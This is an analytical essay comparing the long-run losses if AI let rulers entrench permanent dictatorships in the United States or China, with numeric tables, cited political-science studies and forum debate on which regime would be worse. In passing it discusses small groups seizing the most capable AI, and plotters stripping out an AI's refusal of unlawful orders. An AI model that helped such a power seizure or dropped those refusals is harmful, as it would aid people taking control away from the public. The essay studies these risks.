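Assuming that both countries have an equal chance of another lock-in makes sense if the rival is foreign or worldwide, such as the global dictatorship that the essay predicts. A domestic rival may be more likely in an autocracy, where power is already concentrated and no independent court or legislature can stop one. If the current Chinese leaders did not make their rule permanent, a successor might. The table shows how much this difference in likelihood matters.

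| Yearly chance of a rival lock-in | US loss per head | Chinese loss per head | US loss ÷ Chinese loss | China's total ÷ US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in both | 68 | 44 | 1.55 | 2.6 |
| 10% in both | 7.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 2% in autocracies, 0.5% in democracies | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5% in autocracies, 2% in democracies | 40 | 40 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

If autocracies face a 2% chance of a rival lock-in each year and democracies face 0.5%, China will probably reach a rival lock-in before it becomes a democracy. Its chance of becoming a democracy is 1% in each year of ordinary autocracy, so democracy comes first only about one time in three. On average, China has 80 years before a rival lock-in and is a democracy for 40 of them. The United States has 140 years and is a democracy for 120. If each democratic year is worth 0.8 and each autocratic year 0.2, the loss is 40 for China and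 100 for the United States.

Democracies could instead be more exposed to rival lock-ins, for example if the most capable AI were developed there and a small group could seize it. If the two chances are swapped, the losses per person are equal and China's total loss is four times the American one. The effect of rival lock-ins on the ranking therefore depends on both how likely they are and where they are more likely.

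A permanent regime could also be a good one. Garfinkel notes that automating vote counting and law enforcement might protect democratic institutions from interference, just as it might protect a dictatorship. Suppose autocracies still face a 2% chance of becoming permanent dictatorships, while democracies have a 0.5% chance of becoming permanent democracies and no direct risk of lock-in as dictatorships. With the common transition rates, the United States would end up as a permanent democracy 60% of the time and China 20% of the time. The ratio of losses per head would then approach 3 over a long enough period. The American advantage would last because being a democracy early would raise the chance of remaining one permanently.

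### Why a rival is no excuse

People who seized power permanently could use this reasoning to claim that they had done little harm, since somebody else would have done the same. The strength of this excuse depends on the yearly chance of a rival lock-in, which nobody can check. Raising that chance from 1% to 10% lowers the measured American loss from 68 points to about 8, so plotters have good reason to prefer the higher figure.

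Two groups that were each ready to seize power could also both use this excuse. Each could conclude that its own coup would do people almost no harm, because the other group would otherwise seize power. The population would still lose its future, but neither group would have counted that loss.

People could also still prevent a rival lock-in. If the risk is 1% a year, there is a 37% chance that none occurs within a century, and better safeguards built in that time could raise that chance. An entrenchment today removes the opportunity to build them. If China's measured loss is small only because another dictatorship was likely to follow, preventing a single Chinese entrenchment would achieve less than it seems to, but safeguards against any dictatorship becoming entrenched could be very valuable.

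## Would the two entrenched regimes be equally bad?

The model gives a year under either entrenched regime the same value, 0.2. Many people who compare Chinese and American AI would reject this convenient assumption. Most of them expect a future under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to be worse than one under American control, though some are unsure or lean the other way.

Their arguments mostly concern which country should lead in AI, so they tend to compare Chinese party rule with American democracy. If the United States also became a permanent autocracy, the relevant comparison would instead be between life under an entrenched Chinese party and life under whoever had seized power in America.

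### Life under permanent party rule

A party that nobody could overthrow might not need to be harsh. OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, favours an American lead but expects average welfare under such a party to be fairly high. Rulers police speech largely because they fear losing power. If everyone knew that revolt was hopeless, the party could tolerate some protest, and tiny drones could stop anyone who turned violent. Superintelligent planning could also avoid economic disasters like the Great Leap Forward.

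OscarD admits that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed even when they were secure, and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything. Regimes also repress people for reasons other than fear. Møller and Skaaning (2013), in *Single-Party Autocracies, Ideology, and Repression*, write that all autocracies repress opponents, but those with a guiding ideology also tend to repress people who merely live differently. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* notes that Xi Jinping has cracked down on video games and boy bands, which posed little threat to the government. An automated army would make such a ruler more secure, but it wouldn't remove his other reasons for repression.

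OscarD also gives little weight to the persecution of minorities, because nearly everyone in a Chinese-run far future would probably be culturally Han. But that might be partly because the state had brutally assimilated everyone else, and that assimilation would itself be a harm done by the regime.

Surveys give some support to the prediction of decent welfare. One reader of the essay cited the World Happiness Report, in which people in China rate their lives at 5.9 and people in South Korea, a richer democracy, rate theirs at 6.0. China's score is evidence about ordinary autocracy, not the entrenched kind, but the comparison suggests that someone who cares mainly about satisfaction should put the endpoint well above 0.2. The endpoint should be lower for someone who also values having a say in government.

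OscarD worries mainly about moral progress. Concern for peasants, women, minorities and animals grew through open argument, which OscarD thinks happened mostly in the West. A society run by a few party leaders would have less open argument. It might be pleasant enough but never discover much better ways to live. OscarD thinks Taiwan's openness suggests that the obstacle is the party's system of government, not Chinese culture.

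One commenter on the essay, titotal, objected that it treats the party's present values as fixed, although the leadership's outlook has changed enormously several times in a century. OscarD replied that superintelligence could be used to stop such changes, which seems right for a regime that is permanent by definition. Another reader thought the essay neglected Chinese philosophy, and one mentioned Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that has much in common with utilitarianism. Wei Dai added that the West is also where belief in eternal divine punishment is most common.

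### The comparison with an American autocracy

Kevin Xia asked OscarD whether the United States would stay a democracy after building human-level AI. OscarD answered that a democracy at risk of decline is still better than a country that is already autocratic. That is a good reason to prefer an American lead, but it rests on how likely an American autocracy is and leaves open what one would be like.

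The argument about moral progress also gives no reason to prefer one regime over the other. It depends on people being free to criticise one another and their rulers, and an American dictator could end that freedom as thoroughly as a Chinese one. In a comment on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, sanyer likewise doubts that a democracy's checks and balances would survive once one group controlled a superintelligence.

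In another online discussion, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, several participants think people worry most about a less valuable far future under Chinese control, while others stress the risk that AI itself takes over. One participant considers the fear of a Chinese regime legitimate but doesn't expect an all-powerful American government "to look pretty either".

How the regimes would share wealth is harder to predict. Some people expect China to do better, because its rulers are at least nominally communist and American business owners might keep the profits from AI for themselves. How a country shares wealth now is also a natural guide to how it would share it in the future, and the United States is very rich and very unequal. But Xi has spoken against "welfarism", and in recessions he has preferred supporting industry to giving households money.

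Entrenchment would remove the advantage usually claimed for America, that voters could demand a share of the wealth and change the government every few years. In both countries, a generous income would then depend on what the ruler chose to give. The ruler might give a lot, since making everyone comfortable would cost very little in an automated economy.

### Party rule and personal rule

The two regimes would probably have different origins, which may be a better guide to how they would behave. China's would grow out of a party with long-standing institutions, while an American one would be new, and its founder would have gained power by breaking the rules that limited earlier leaders.

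Recent history suggests that such a regime would centre on one person. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2023) observe in *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* that most new autocracies of this century arose when elected leaders dismantled democracy. They blame personalist parties, which exist mainly to advance a leader's career. A coup by soldiers or AI developers could start with a group in charge, but nothing would guarantee that the group kept sharing power.

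Political scientists have found that personal rule tends to be worse than other autocracy in several ways. The abstract of *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, reports that repression increases as a dictator concentrates power. UChicago Harris' *New research from Harris scholars finds that “personalist” autocracies underperform economically* (2025) describes a study of 179 countries between 1960 and 2010 by Christopher Blattman, Scott Gehlbach and Zeyang Yu. The study found that autocracies with working parties, legislatures or other constraints grew about as fast as democracies, while personalist ones grew more slowly and had less private investment, poorer public services and more conflict.

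Møller and Skaaning compared how autocracies treated people between 1976 and 2007. Single-party regimes violated physical integrity rights, such as freedom from torture and political killing, less than personalist and military regimes did. But they restricted speech, assembly, religion and movement about as much as other autocracies, and communist regimes restricted these liberties more. An earlier study by Christian Davenport, which covered 1976 to 1996 and used a broader measure of civil liberties, found that single-party regimes were the least repressive on both counts.

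If these patterns held, Americans would face more violence from their government, and Chinese residents would have less freedom to speak, worship and organise. Which is worse depends on how one weighs these harms, though many people would fear torture more than censorship.

Automation could change these patterns, however. Davenport attributes them to the mass party, which gives rulers ways to influence people without force. A ruler with automated police and soldiers would need the party's members less and might stop listening to them. Xi has already removed some limits on his power. A permanent Chinese regime could therefore become a personal one too, which would shrink the difference between the two countries.

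Some of the harms of personal rule might also disappear. Investors avoid personalist regimes partly because a dictator can change policy on a whim, but a dictator who owned an automated economy might not need investors. Poor public services are more likely to persist. Blattman and colleagues trace them to rulers' weak incentives to provide benefits for everyone and strong incentives to reward a small circle. A ruler who couldn't lose power would have even less reason to please the public.

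### Would American law and culture soften the regime?

JenniferRM, a commenter on the *Why Should I Assume* post, thinks culture restrains American leaders even when institutions fail. She argues that Donald Trump's most loyal helpers come from families that have lived for generations in a free society under the rule of law. She adds that an American AI would learn from centuries of writing about rights and equality.

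A dictator might keep much of this inheritance. Contract law, local government and churches wouldn't threaten him, and leaving them alone would make the country easier to run. But the restraint JenniferRM describes depends on helpers who hesitate, and full automation would let the ruler do without them. The regime's founders would also be people whom American culture had failed to restrain. An AI that refused unlawful orders because of the text it was trained on would obstruct entrenchment, so plotters would have good reason to remove that tendency.

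Chinese tradition also has limits on rulers. In the same discussion, Mitchell Porter mentions the mandate of heaven, the old doctrine that an oppressive ruler loses the right to govern and that people may then revolt. Both this doctrine and American impeachment would offer little protection against a ruler whom nobody can remove.

Differences in popular values may also be smaller than people assume. Another commenter cites a 2011 study by the political scientist Christian Welzel, which used surveys from 87 countries, 15 of them in Asia. Support for personal autonomy, equality and free expression was lower in Asia on average, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once Welzel accounted for education and access to knowledge. However, the surveys measured the values of populations, which a ruler might not share.

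### The character of the ruler

Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on OscarD's essay, suggests assuming from the start that power is concentrated and asking what the leaders would do with it. He cares most about how they would work out what to do, for instance whether they would use new technology to become wiser. That depends heavily on who the leaders are, and the same country could produce very different leaders.

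The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that people who become global dictators would probably have worse values than is ideal, because the struggle for power favours the manipulative and the sadistic. A reader replied that this has been true historically but might not be true of an AI takeover by a person, which could require less political manoeuvring and more technical foresight. The reader also thought the ideal was the wrong standard, because a dictator could fall well short of it and still have values no worse than the average person's, which the reader doesn't rate highly.

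This doubt affects the two countries differently. A Chinese ruler would have spent decades rising through party politics, where manoeuvring matters a lot. An American ruler might have come from politics, the army or an AI company. If the reader is right, an AI developer who seized power could have better values than MacAskill fears. But being willing to take a country from its voters is evidence of bad values, and technical skill does little to offset it.

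A small chance of a cruel ruler could matter more than all of these differences. A regime of mass torture scored at −1,000 on the earlier scale from 0 to 100 would score −10 in the model. If such a regime were one percentage point more likely in one country, the average endpoint there would be about 0.1 lower. Elias Au-Yeung, another commenter on the essay, thinks outcomes would vary more under American leadership, which might make the worst ones more likely there.

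David Althaus reported survey evidence that points the other way. He and his colleagues asked people in several countries questions such as whether they would create a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever. About 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently agreed with such statements, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully. Althaus's co-author Clare Harris replied that the main results hardly changed when the researchers included inattentive respondents. Even so, online surveys are weak evidence about abstract questions, and weaker evidence about the few people who might rule.

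### How large would the difference have to be?

Because a loss is the baseline minus the endpoint, uncertainty about an endpoint cancels out if it is equally likely to be better or worse than assumed. The ranking changes only if there is reason to think that one regime would be worse on average. Write b for the average yearly value of a country's baseline and e for its endpoint. Losses per head are equal when

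e(US) − e(China) = b(US) − b(China)

On the status-quo baseline, the right side is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the Chinese endpoint stays at 0.2, the American one would have to be 0.8, twice the value of a year in China today, which seems implausibly good for a permanent dictatorship. Alternatively, the American endpoint could stay at 0.2 and the Chinese one fall to −0.4.

The table gives the necessary differences for other baselines. The last column holds the American endpoint at 0.2 and uses a ratio of four Chinese residents to one American.

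| Baseline | Years counted | American endpoint must be higher by this much for equal losses per head | Chinese endpoint must be higher by this much for equal total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Any | 0.60 | 0 |
| Expected future, common rates | 50 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Expected future, common rates | 200 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Expected future, common rates | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Expected future, different rates | 200 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
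| Expected future, different rates | 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Best attainable | Any | 0 | 0.60 |

With common rates, the American head start never exceeds 40 points per head, while a difference between the endpoints adds up every year. At these rates, the Chinese loss per head could never overtake the American one if the endpoints were equal, but it would do so after about 400 years if the American endpoint were only 0.1 higher.

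The totals are most sensitive to the assumed endpoints under the status-quo baseline, where they start out equal. Raising the Chinese endpoint from 0.2 to 0.3 halves China's total loss, while lowering the American endpoint from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the American total by only an eighth, because fewer people live there and each was already losing a lot.

If a secure party allowed slightly more freedom than China has today, as OscarD hopefully predicts, China's endpoint would be above 0.4. Entrenchment would then be a gain for Chinese residents against the status-quo baseline, but still a loss against the expected-future baseline, because they would have lost their chance of democracy. The same reasoning about secure rulers applies to America. If both endpoints rose to 0.4, the losses per head over 200 years with common rates would be 93 in the United States and 55 in China. China's total loss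 would still be more than twice America's.

The evidence on personal rule is some reason to put the American endpoint lower, and the possible survival of American law and culture is some reason to put it higher. Neither seems strong enough to justify a difference of more than about 0.1, and the direction of any difference is unclear. A difference that small would not make losses per head equal within 200 years in any expected-future case in the table.

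### Effects on other countries

The model counts only residents, but about 6.6 billion people live outside China and the United States. If an entrenched regime in either country harmed each of them by a little over 0.04 a year, the harm abroad would equal that country's domestic loss on the status-quo baseline. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* treats stopping autocracies from dominating the world as a separate task from stopping them at home.

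Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that China's influence should be feared. It says the Chinese Communist Party's exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere suppress dissent. It describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for its use. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, cheap Chinese models and data centres have spread through poorer countries, and the best models make large-scale automated repression possible. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to bring about the first world. It competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from these controls.

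The political scientist Jeffrey Ding rejects the choice between two worlds. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he calls it a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression becoming entrenched around the world. He compares this reasoning to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy, and quotes two internet scholars who doubt that Chinese-style infrastructure makes governments more repressive if they haven't already embraced authoritarianism. This is a good reply to the idea that Chinese technology would turn democracies into autocracies, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's narrower point that such technology helps existing autocrats, who rule many people.

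Conquest would do far more harm than exports. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery considers the fear that China would overthrow Western governments unfounded, and finds it more plausible that China would use AI to protect its own regime from being overthrown. A commenter on the *Why Should I Assume* post expects an American AI to be more dangerous to other countries. Chinese rulers might see their values as suited to China and leave foreigners to their own, while Americans tend to believe that their values are right for everyone. An American dictator might drop those values but could still keep the habit of intervening abroad.

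Anthropic's paper assumes that the country leading in AI remains a democracy. If a small group seized the United States, it would also take over that lead and the military, which is the route to world rule that Forethought described. So as long as America is ahead in AI, an American autocracy would probably be more dangerous to other countries than a Chinese one. If people elsewhere lost just 0.05 a year more under the American autocracy, that difference alone would exceed either country's domestic loss on the status-quo baseline.
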